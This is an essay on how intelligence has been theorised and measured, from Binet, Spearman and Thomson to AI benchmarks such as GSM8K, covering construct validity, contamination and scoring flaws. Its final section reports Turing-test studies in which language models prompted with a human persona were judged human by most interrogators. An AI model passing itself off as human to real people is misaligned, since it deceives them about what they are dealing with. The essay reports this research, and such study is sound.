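# From theories of intelligence to AI benchmarks: what is lost between the idea and the test

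## What lies between a theory of intelligence and a test

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have proposed theories of it and built tests for it since the early twentieth century, and they still disagree about what it consists of. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have adopted both the word and the practice of testing. They rate their systems mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Many current benchmarks are for language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The result is usually the percentage of questions a model got right.

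Getting from a theory to a test score takes several steps. Someone takes a property from the theory, such as reasoning, defines it more narrowly, chooses tasks that fit the definition and writes a rule for marking the answers. Then someone, often a different person, draws a conclusion about the property from the score. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a similar sequence from the social sciences and observe that machine-learning researchers often seem to jump from a loose idea straight to a test. When that happens, people who disagree about a score cannot easily tell whether they disagree about what reasoning is or about how to test for it.

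### Constructs and operational definitions

A construct is a property, such as intelligence, reasoning or anxiety, that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from performance. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) tied constructs to predictions that a person who has the attribute will, in a given situation, act in a given way with a stated probability. Mathematical ability is a construct, but the share of questions that a system answers correctly from one algebra textbook is not, because anyone can count it.

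One way to avoid arguing about a construct is to give it an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued for such definitions in 1927, with length as his main example. People measure a table with a ruler, but the distance to the moon by timing light. Bridgman held that these are, strictly, two concepts, and that they can share a name only as long as the two procedures agree wherever both can be applied. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already treated intelligence similarly in 1923, as whatever the tests test.

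Defining a concept by the procedure used to measure it makes the concept clear, but it also means the definition can no longer be wrong. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an experimenter can define hunger as the hours since an animal last ate, but a theorist who means the body's need for food will reject that definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard strict operationalism as extreme and outmoded. Researchers still use a milder version, in which they state a procedure but leave open whether it captures the whole concept.

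People can develop a good measure before they have a finished theory. Cronbach and Meehl gave the thermometer as an example. People first judged heat by touch, then noticed that a column of mercury rose when things felt hotter. Observers agreed more about the height of the mercury than about how hot things felt, and melting points measured with it were nearly constant. By the time the kinetic theory of heat explained why the mercury moved, touch, the original standard, had become less trustworthy than the thermometer. People who hope that tests of intelligence will improve along with theories of it are hoping for a similar process.

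### From "reasoning" to "90%"

The benchmark GSM8K illustrates what happens between a theory of intelligence and a test. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, introduced it as a way to probe the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school math problems and became one of the most widely used tests in the field.

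Each step can go wrong in two ways, which the psychologist Messick described in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). A test may be too narrow and miss part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or too broad, so that scores depend on something unrelated (construct-irrelevant variance). Unrelated factors can lower scores, as when a history test requires difficult reading, or raise them, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test.

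**Naming the construct.** Suppose a theory makes reasoning a central part of intelligence. Choosing reasoning as the construct leaves out other parts, such as learning a new skill or remembering an old one. The word "reasoning" is also quite ambiguous, because philosophers, psychologists and educators all use it and, as Wallach and colleagues note, contest its meaning.

**Reasoning becomes multi-step problems.** In GSM8K, reasoning means solving multi-step problems, which is the closest it comes to a definition. This leaves out reasoning that doesn't proceed step by step to a known answer, such as weighing conflicting evidence or noticing that a question makes no sense. Scores also depend on avoiding slips. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will solve 94% of two-step problems but only 78% of eight-step ones, even if it knows how to solve both.

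**Multi-step problems become school word problems in English.** GSM8K's problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six. The benchmark leaves out geometry, proof and problems that require thinking about the real situation. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, distinguish such problems from those that plain arithmetic can solve, and they place GSM8K's items in the plain-arithmetic class. For example, if Steve cuts one-metre planks from four planks of 2.5 metres, arithmetic gives ten, but the half-metre ends do not join up, so he gets only eight. When they gave 287 word problems of both kinds to five models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2025, the newest models were nearly perfect on the plain ones but still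 showed weaknesses where the situation was odd or nonsensical.

The list of abilities let in at this step is longer:

- *Reading.* Cobbe and colleagues themselves put the difficulty partly in interpreting the question.
- *Calculation.* They gave their models a calculator, but the benchmark does not require one. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a variant of GSM8K that keeps the problems and enlarges the numbers. It cut the score of one early model from 19.7% to 5.0%, though the reasoning needed had not changed.
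- *Familiarity with American life.* Most of the problems have a setting in the United States, and *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) reports that every model it tested did worse when the same kind of problem moved to another culture. The strongest models lost least.
- *Memory of the test.* Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is the machine version of Messick's familiar reading passage. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point to significant drops in performance on freshly written questions of the same kind, and they take contamination to be the likely cause.

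Knowledge of English probably belongs on that list too, but its effect is easy to overstate. Models long scored lower on translated GSM8K problems than on the English originals. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) traces much of that gap to translation errors and to the way researchers ran the test. When these problems were fixed, the gap shrank, and for some languages it disappeared, especially with large models. Even when an unrelated ability plausibly affects a score, researchers still need to measure how much.

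GSM8K is scored by exact matching: a program takes the final number from the model's answer and compares it with the key. This is the most common scoring rule in the field, and a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% used it at least in part. It is easy to run and needs no judge, but it ignores the reasoning, which the test was meant to measure. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged from the start that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed steps. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that, for three small models, between 44% and 63% of correct GSM8K answers came with reasoning that fell below the study's standard of soundness. This shows that correct answers can often come with unsound reasoning, but the figures do not carry over to the best systems, because these models are weak by current standards and the share depends on how strictly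 soundness is judged.

Exact matching makes a benchmark score depend partly on how a model formats its answers. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, describe a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream bars to which the answer is seven dollars. The marking program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question wrote its prices with two decimals. Other questions contain errors themselves. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) quotes one in which ten cow stalls become twenty halfway through. Truong and colleagues put the share of invalid questions in GSM8K at only about 5%, but DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom in their comparison to second from the top after the benchmark was revised.

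Interpreting a test score can turn it into a broader claim than the test supports. A model that correctly answers 1,187 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set scores 90%. This means that, under this marking program, the model gave the expected final number for 90% of these English word problems. "The model reasons at 90%" leaves out those conditions and credits reasoning with whatever reading, calculation, memory and formatting contributed. It also treats the percentage as a position on a scale of reasoning, although the same model would have scored lower on harder questions.

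Even using a single average involves an assumption. Truong and colleagues prove that if the total score contains all the information that a model's answers give about its ability, then the answers to every question must depend on the same single ability. The chance of a right answer to question *j* is then σ(θ − z<sub>j</sub>), where θ is the model's ability, z<sub>j</sub> is the difficulty of the question, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. This formula cannot describe a model that reads well but calculates badly. Real benchmarks may fit it closely enough for the average to be useful, but this needs to be checked.

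Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K in detail and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics. They ask for more clarity where the interpretation extends from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Their assessment seems right, because most of the problem comes from that extension, and a more modest claim would remove much of it.

### Reliability and construct validity

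In psychology, a test's reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when repeated. Reliability is a particular problem for AI systems. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* that changes a person would hardly notice, such as reversing the order of the questions, can substantially alter a language model's answers.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim made about the construct. A test can be reliable without it. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of racing someone at sudoku to find out who is smarter. The faster player may win every time, but the race would still be a poor test of intelligence. The program that rejects "$7.00" is also perfectly consistent.

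Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself, so whether GSM8K is valid depends on what its scores are taken to mean. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. This is fair evidence that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra problems, but much weaker evidence of expert human reasoning, which includes common sense and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The further a claim goes beyond the tasks tested, the more support it needs, and that support comes in three main kinds.

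*Coverage of the construct* means that the tasks sample everything the construct includes. A reasoning test with only GSM8K problems lacks this coverage because it has no problem like Steve's planks.

*Agreement with other measures.* Scores on a test should correlate more strongly with scores on tests of the same construct than with scores on tests of different ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly as a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. Either the reasoning benchmarks fail to isolate reasoning or, as the researchers acknowledge is possible, one broad ability drives the scores on both kinds of benchmark.

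*Prediction of outcomes.* A score should forecast something that matters outside the test, as measures of cognitive ability in people forecast school grades.

Writers differ over how to classify these types of validity. Cronbach and Meehl listed construct validity as one type among several, Messick treated all the others as part of it, and Salaudeen and colleagues separate the types again. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because a broad claim about reasoning needs all three kinds of support under any of these schemes.

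### Why builders still need a fixed score

AI laboratories have good reasons to keep using single scores, despite the many gaps in the reasoning that connects a theory of intelligence to a test.

Researchers need benchmarks to compare methods. Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K to study two ways of making a model better at mathematics. In one, they trained it further on worked solutions. In the other, they also trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the most promising of 100 attempts. The verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. This useful finding holds whether or not GSM8K measures reasoning, because both methods were tested on the same problems and marked the same way. Flaws in a test largely cancel out when they affect both methods equally. The effects are not always equal, as DeepSeek-R1's jump in the rankings shows, but a fixed test at least lets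 researchers find and correct the difference.

Developers also use scores to decide what to train, where to put money and computing power, and which weaknesses to work on next. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if a benchmark misses the ability developers care about, further training turns into teaching to the test. In favour of using scores this way, they say that changes in method that raise scores across several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too.

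Companies also have to decide whether a system is good enough and safe enough to release for a given use, and regulators set their own limits. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying a model as a systemic risk, which brings heavier obligations. These decisions require a threshold, and therefore a number measured the same way for everyone.

A benchmark can predict performance well and still fail as a measure of intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl imagined an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks. The employer doesn't care about blocks or need to know what trait the test measures, as long as the score predicts who will do the work well. Many benchmarks likewise predict performance without establishing what trait they measure.

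The arrangement works best when the employer knows what the job is. Cronbach and Meehl argued that the user of a test has to rely on a fairly general construct to make predictions about new situations. Someone comparing two training methods can mostly do without one. A company that releases a general-purpose assistant cannot list in advance what people will ask of it, so it has to argue from the score to some broader ability. That argument depends heavily on whether the benchmark measured reasoning or skill at writing "$7".

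## 1904 to 1955: psychologists build tests before they agree on a theory

In the early 1900s the Paris schools planned special classes for children who could not keep up in ordinary ones. The psychologist Alfred Binet, who sat on a committee that dealt with the problem, and his colleague Théodore Simon built a scale of thirty short tests to decide which children belonged in these classes. *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) explained why existing judgements were unreliable. Doctors listened to the parents and hardly looked at the child. Parents who wanted a child to stay in the regular school would insist that he understood everything, and parents who hoped for free board in an institution might coach him to seem backward.

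Binet and Simon's easiest test was to follow a lighted match with the eyes. In later ones, the child had to tell chocolate from a block of wood, put five weights in order, and explain the difference between esteem and affection. Binet had little patience with psychologists who designed tests from theory and never took them into a school, and compared them to colonists who advance into Algeria only on the map, in their dressing gowns. He and Simon chose their tests by trial, first at the Salpêtrière hospital and then in primary schools, and discarded many others. They dropped a test of memorising prose for five minutes because a child's attention could wander in that time.

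Binet had a theory of sorts. Minton (1998), in an introduction to Binet's paper, explains that Francis Galton, who made the first attempt to measure intelligence, believed it depended on the sharpness of the senses. Binet thought the essential faculty was judgment, or good sense, and pointed to Helen Keller, who was very intelligent although she was deaf and blind. But his scale followed this idea only loosely. It included tests for infants, who cannot take a test of judgment, and several tests of memory. Binet also wanted to measure natural intelligence apart from schooling, so no child had to read or write. Yet in one test children had to find rhymes for *obéissance*, and in another they had to say how a poppy is like blood, although Binet knew that some Paris children had never seen a poppy.

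Binet held that a result described only the child's present state, and he declined to say what had caused that state or whether it would improve. Strictly speaking, he wrote, the scale did not measure intelligence. It could only rank children, because two minds can't be laid side by side and compared like two sticks. He added that for practical purposes the ranking was as good as a measure, and his successors mostly treated it as one.

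### From a ranking to an IQ

In 1908 Binet and Simon sorted the tests by the age at which an average child could pass them. A child who passed the tests for eight-year-olds, but none for older children, had a mental age of eight. Akbay notes in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, a critical history of the field, that Binet's attitude changed as he revised the scale. The later versions left less to the examiner's interpretation, and by 1911 he was ranking ordinary children too.

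In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, because being two years behind matters more at six than at twelve. A six-year-old with a mental age of four gets 4/6, or 0.67, while a twelve-year-old with a mental age of ten gets 10/12, or 0.83. Lewis Terman of Stanford University multiplied this quotient by 100 and used it in his Stanford-Binet test of 1916, which made the intelligence quotient, or IQ, famous.

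Terman and a colleague tested almost 2,300 children and based their statistics on 905 of them. These children came from Californian schools of average social standing, and most were white and middle-class. Terman left out children born abroad. He added 40 items and adjusted the set until the average child of each age scored about 100. The scores formed a nearly symmetrical bell curve, and he concluded from this that intelligence varies continuously, with no natural line between the dull and the bright.

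Terman's choice of items largely produced the curve, because a different mix of easy and hard items would have given the same children a different distribution. In 1937 he and Maud Merrill acknowledged that they had to assume intelligence follows a bell curve to get a scale with equal units, and that they would have needed such a scale to check the assumption. They compared this to lifting oneself over a fence by one's bootstraps. In their revision of the scale that year, they also removed tests that seemed unfair to one sex, so boys and girls had similar averages partly by design.

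The quotient also changed with age. David Wechsler, a hospital psychologist in New York, calculated that a child who always scored two standard deviations below the average for their age, lower than about 98% of children, would have an IQ of 76 at six, 81 at ten and 84 at fourteen. He gave up mental age and defined IQ by how far a person scored from the average for their age group. Modern tests do the same, so an IQ is no longer a quotient.

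In 1917 and 1918, psychologists under Robert Yerkes tested about 1.7 million US Army recruits. Men who could read English took a written test, Army Alpha, and the others took a picture test, Army Beta. According to History Matters, a teaching archive of American history, the programme gave the young profession new credibility and set off a public dispute about the tests.

People were most alarmed by the finding that the average recruit had a mental age of about fourteen. Earlier and smaller studies had put the adult average at sixteen, and people took the new figure to mean that America was a nation of children. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Boring sensibly concluded that the old figure was wrong and that whatever the tests measured stopped growing at about fourteen. He also mentioned competent Army surgeons who had scored low. Alpha had tight time limits, and a recent immigrant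 had little chance of answering its questions about American brands and baseball players.

The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the Army tests in a series of essays. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) argued that readers mistake the test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers. People have learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers or in bricks, but he argued that they had not learned to isolate intelligence. A week later, in *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests*, Lippmann (1922) imagined a committee of sports experts who had one hour to test the athletic capacity of all men for their whole careers. Binet had already made the foot-rule objection in 1905, and Terman and Merrill accepted it in 1937.

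### Spearman finds one factor in school marks

The British psychologist Charles Spearman was meanwhile looking for a theory. For a study published in 1904, a year before Binet's scale, he deliberately left intelligence undefined at the start and collected anything that might count as a measure of it. His sources included examination results, teachers' impressions and, in a Berkshire village, the oldest pupil's opinion of which schoolmates had common sense. He then calculated how well these rankings agreed with one another and with tests of hearing, sight and touch.

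His best-known figures come from a preparatory school for boys. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

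All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. Boys who were good at classics tended to be good at everything else measured, even telling two musical tones apart. The correlations also fall from left to right and from top to bottom, with a couple of ties and one reversal. Spearman called this order a hierarchy and thought it far too regular to be chance.

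A single shared ability would explain it. Suppose that one general factor, *g*, is all that the tests have in common, and that test *i* correlates with it by an amount λ<sub>i</sub>, called its loading. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings:

r<sub>ij</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>λ<sub>j</sub>

For any four tests, r<sub>13</sub>r<sub>24</sub> equals λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>3</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>λ<sub>4</sub>, and r<sub>14</sub>r<sub>23</sub> is the product of the same four loadings. So the tetrad difference, r<sub>13</sub>r<sub>24</sub> − r<sub>14</sub>r<sub>23</sub>, should be zero. Spearman did not use this formula in 1904, but it later became his standard check for *g*, and *The Abilities of Man* (Spearman, 1927) gave it a central place.

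For classics, English, pitch and music, in that order, the table gives

0.66 × 0.51 − 0.63 × 0.54 = 0.3366 − 0.3402 = −0.0036

which is very close to zero. Other sets of four do worse. French, English, mathematics and pitch can give a difference of 0.11, the largest in the table. The school had fewer than forty boys, and chance could easily produce an error of that size, so the figures are compatible with a single factor but a weak proof of one.

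Spearman's bolder argument relied on a correction he had worked out for errors of measurement, which weaken correlations. In the village school, the rankings for intelligence correlated with those for the senses at only 0.38 on average. But the intelligence rankings correlated with each other at only 0.55, and the sensory rankings at 0.25. Dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 gives a corrected correlation of about 1. Spearman concluded that whatever the different kinds of intelligence share is the same thing that the senses share.

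To test the method, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated by 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, as it should have. The experiment shows that the formula can recover a common target when there is one and the errors are independent. Spearman knew that both conditions held for the shooters, but for the schoolchildren he had to assume that the errors were independent and infer that there was a common target.

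Spearman estimated that classics correlated 0.99 with general intelligence, mathematics 0.86, music 0.70 and the judging of weights 0.44. His estimate for telling apart two nearly identical tones was 0.94, and he recommended this task as an unrivalled way to study the general factor. A year later, Binet dismissed the senses as almost irrelevant, so the two founders of the field disagreed about what an intelligence test should contain.

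### Thomson gets the same table from dice

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed that a hierarchy can appear without a general factor. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he used dice in place of abilities. A boy's score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to that test, and some dice counted toward more than one test. If one test uses *n* dice, another uses *m*, and they share *k*, the correlation between them is k/√(nm). Two of his tests had 20 and 21 dice and shared five, so their correlation is 5/√420, or 0.244.

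Thomson spread 145 dice over ten tests. Of these, 109 counted in a single test and 36 in several, but none counted in more than five, so there was no general factor. He and his students then threw all 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and applied the criterion Spearman was then using. A value close to 1 was supposed to indicate a general factor, and the dice gave 1.04. Thomson also calculated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to begin to tell Thomson's table from one with a real general factor.

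Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice to get this result. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but argued that Spearman's criterion could not detect it or many others like it.

In later work Thomson no longer needed the careful arrangement. Suppose the mind contains a large number *N* of small, independent abilities, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on some of them at random. Test *i* uses a fraction p<sub>i</sub> of the bonds and test *j* a fraction p<sub>j</sub>. They will share about p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>N bonds, and the rule for dice gives the expected correlation:

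r<sub>ij</sub> = p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>N / √(p<sub>i</sub>N × p<sub>j</sub>N) = √(p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>)

If one test uses 6,400 of 10,000 bonds (64%) and another uses 3,600 (36%), they share about 2,304. Their correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of 6,400 × 3,600, or 2,304/4,800 = 0.48. A believer in *g* would explain the same correlation by giving the tests loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, whose product is also 0.48. The two explanations give the same correlation for every pair of tests, because √p<sub>i</sub>, the square root of the proportion of bonds a test uses, takes the place of the loading λ<sub>i</sub> in Spearman's formula. The tetrad differences are therefore also zero, although the bond model contains no general ability.

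Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, remembered feeling "something near panic" when he saw this. Thomson wrote in 1916 that general ability might well exist, but that the correlations did not show whether it did.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sides with Spearman. If any bond can help with any test, he argues, then the stock of bonds is just general ability cut into small pieces, and the fractions are loadings under another name. He has a point, since a person with more or better bonds would do better at everything. But the two theories differ about causes. If *g* is one thing, such as the speed of the nerves, a change in it should move all scores together. In Thomson's model there may be no single cause, and improving some of the bonds would help only the tests that use them. Correlations between test scores cannot settle which theory is right, so the evidence has to come from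 elsewhere, such as studies of training or the brain.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies this kind of analysis to AI scores, separates two meanings of *g* that tend to be confused in the dispute. Psychometric *g* is a statistical summary that typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the differences in people's scores across a set of tests, while psychological *g* is a cause inside the person. The summary is among the best-established findings in psychology, but Kovacs and Conway (2016) write that if there is a single cause behind it, nobody has identified it yet.

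### Thurstone and Cattell split the factor

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone changed his mind about intelligence more than once. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium, he described it partly as the capacity to hold back an instinctive reaction and reconsider it. In 1924 he called it abstract thinking. Factor analysis is a family of methods that explain the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved variables, and in the 1930s Thurstone developed a form of it that could extract several factors at once. He then used a large battery of tests to derive seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

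Spearman found one factor where Thurstone found seven, partly because they used different tests and partly because different sets of factors can describe the same correlations. For example, in a set of verbal and spatial tests, any two tests of the same kind might correlate 0.65, and a verbal test might correlate 0.33 with a spatial one. One analyst could describe this with a general factor on which every test loads 0.7, and a second factor on which verbal tests load 0.4 and spatial tests −0.4. These loadings give a correlation of 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 for two tests of the same kind and 0.7² − 0.4² = 0.33 for a mixed pair.

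Another analyst turns the two axes by 45 degrees. Verbal tests now load about 0.78 on one factor and 0.21 on the other, and spatial tests do the reverse. The new factors reproduce exactly the same correlations, but a verbal and a spatial ability have replaced the general factor.

Thurstone preferred factor solutions in which each test depends mainly on a few factors, which he called simple structure. Factors are easier to name in such a solution, which is a reason to choose it as a description but doesn't show that the mind has those parts. Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, called factors "fictitious tests" that stand for certain aspects of the mind.

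Thurstone's abilities also correlated with one another, so researchers could bring back a general factor at a higher level. Most researchers eventually settled on a hierarchy. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023), which compares IQ tests with AI benchmarks, describes the popular version that John Carroll published in 1993. Carroll's hierarchy has the general factor, *g*, at the top, broad families of ability below it and single tasks at the bottom.

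Two of the broad abilities go back to Cattell, who divided *g* in the early 1940s. Kovacs and Conway (2019) define fluid ability as the ability to solve problems in new situations where acquired skill and knowledge are of no use. Testers usually measure it with puzzles made of shapes. Crystallised ability is the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired, such as vocabulary. Both correlations and ageing support the distinction. Fluid ability tends to decline earlier in adult life, while vocabulary holds up well into old age.

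Binet had tried to keep schooling out of his scale, with mixed success. Cattell's scheme gave knowledge its own score, but it did not get rid of *g*. Kovacs and Conway note that fluid ability and *g* are almost impossible to tell apart statistically, so it is hard to say whether Cattell had found part of general intelligence or its core.

### "Intelligence is what the tests test"

In 1923, when theorists disagreed about intelligence and newspapers were reporting the Army results, Boring proposed starting from the tests themselves. He wrote that measurable intelligence should at first mean only the ability to score well on an intelligence test. He meant this definition to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people often quote it as a joke or a confession of failure. He also wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence".

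The definition resolved the apparent paradox of the low-scoring surgeons, since a man can be an excellent surgeon without much of what the tests test. It also ruled out the idea that the whole mind stops growing at fourteen, because knowledge and special skills keep accumulating.

But a few paragraphs later Boring went beyond his definition and described intelligence as a common factor in many abilities, something like the power of an engine. When critics complained that timed tests penalise slow and careful people, he answered that such people had less power and had to take the hill in low gear. He was assuming that speed is part of intelligence, and his only support was that the tests had time limits. His definition also gives no way to choose between tests. When Terman and Merrill dropped items on which one sex did better, they changed what the test tested, and under Boring's definition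 nobody can ask whether the change brought the test closer to intelligence or took it further away.

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, defend the slogan on different grounds. They use the mutualism model, in which separate abilities help one another grow. A child with a good memory picks up words faster, for example, and a larger vocabulary makes new things easier to remember. Over time all the abilities become correlated, even though they never had a common cause. In that case *g* is an index, like the cost of living, which summarizes many prices but causes none of them. It would be pointless to look for *g* in the genes or the brain, and researchers would choose between weighted sums of scores on practical grounds, according to which predicts better.

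This position is stronger than Boring's because it explains why the score may not measure any underlying attribute. But it depends on the mutualism model, and a positive manifold cannot establish that model any more than it could establish Spearman's. Somebody also has to decide which abilities go into the index. An intelligence test that leaves out reasoning is a poor one even if it predicts something well, just as a cost-of-living index is poor if it leaves out rent.

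### Cronbach and Meehl's network

In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct such as intelligence gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. They agreed that nobody could define intelligence by pointing at it, but they did not want to define it by a single test.

For intelligence, such a network might include the claims that scores rise through childhood, that children with higher scores need fewer lessons to learn an unfamiliar skill, and that practising one kind of puzzle does little for the other kinds. Each of these claims can turn out false. If high scorers need as many lessons as other children, the test may not measure intelligence, the theory may be wrong about how intelligence affects learning, or the experiment may have been flawed. Boring's definition ruled out the first of these explanations.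 Researchers have to find out which explanation is right, and may then revise the test, the theory or both.

If the network of laws is loose, researchers can explain away almost any failed prediction by blaming the experiment or adding another condition to the theory, so they learn little from the failure. Cronbach and Meehl's proposal therefore needs laws definite enough to fail, but psychologists had few of those for intelligence and mostly had more correlations.

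Akbay argues that in intelligence research, the process by which tests and theory corrected each other was circular. Binet checked his scale against teachers' opinions, although it was partly meant to replace subjective opinions. In 1919 Terman cited the similar scores that different examiners got as evidence of validity, although this shows reliability rather than validity. In 1937 he judged the new Stanford-Binet by its agreement with the old one. Wechsler criticised this kind of validation and then used the same criteria. Factor analysts derived their theories from the correlations among existing tests, and later psychologists judged new tests by whether they measured the factors in those theories.

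Some circularity is unavoidable at the start of a science, as it was when the thermometer was developed. Akbay complains that intelligence testing never got the kind of theory that eventually supported the thermometer. He calls this "degenerate bootstrapping" and observes that the main IQ tests have kept much the same content and format for a century, though they have become more reliable and less biased.

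Defenders of *g* can reply that it predicts success at school and at work. They can also cite Krakauer, who reports that general factors from separately constructed batteries correlate above 0.95. Akbay answers that schoolwork resembles the tests, that the correlation with actual job performance is only about 0.2, and that batteries with similar contents are bound to agree. Thomson's model could also explain the agreement, because two large samples from the same pool of bonds would agree closely.

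Akbay is probably too strict about school grades. Grades from a teacher who has never seen a child's test score are real evidence of whether the test predicts schoolwork, even when the tasks are similar. Binet needed that prediction to place pupils, and the tests got better at it. They also produced a large body of stable facts that any theory now has to explain. The first half-century achieved much less on the question of what intelligence is. Its clearest result may be Thomson's, which showed that the method most psychologists were using could not answer that question.

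## 1950 to 2018: how AI research tested its machines

While psychologists argued about what their tests measured, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machines that needed no definition of intelligence. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with the question of whether machines can think and, within a page, replaces it with a game. Turing wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the word "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd.

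### The imitation game

Turing's game begins with a man and a woman answering typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong just as often if a machine took the man's part.

Typing hides bodies and voices, and it lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The sample answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is 100 too low. A machine might have to make such mistakes, because fast and perfect arithmetic would give it away. Turing admitted that a machine might think in a way very different from a person's and lose the game for that reason. He called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble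 anyone if a machine could play well. Losing the game would therefore be weak evidence that a machine cannot think, although winning would still be evidence that it can.

Turing left much of the procedure open. In one place the machine plays against a woman, and in another against a man. He did not say who should judge, how many games to play or what error rate counts as success. The closest he came to setting a pass mark was to predict that, in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He may not have wanted a working test. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in an introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)*, thought he meant the paper as propaganda for taking computers seriously. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, describes the game as a philosophical device that people have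 mistaken for a test.

People ran it as a test anyway. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 students and paid online workers for a three-player version. Each interrogator held two typed conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, then judged which was the human. In some games the language models were also told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. The study also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

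| Program | Played the character? | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 in character over the real person in almost three games out of four. Whether the other programs passed depends on the pass mark. Without the character, GPT-4.5 usually lost, but interrogators picked the real person only 64% of the time, which meets Turing's forecast. ELIZA missed it by about seven points. The pass mark also mattered a year earlier in Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, where interrogators talked to one partner at a time and judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of conversations. GPT-4 passes if the standard is 50%, but not if it has to match real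 people, who were judged human 67% of the time.

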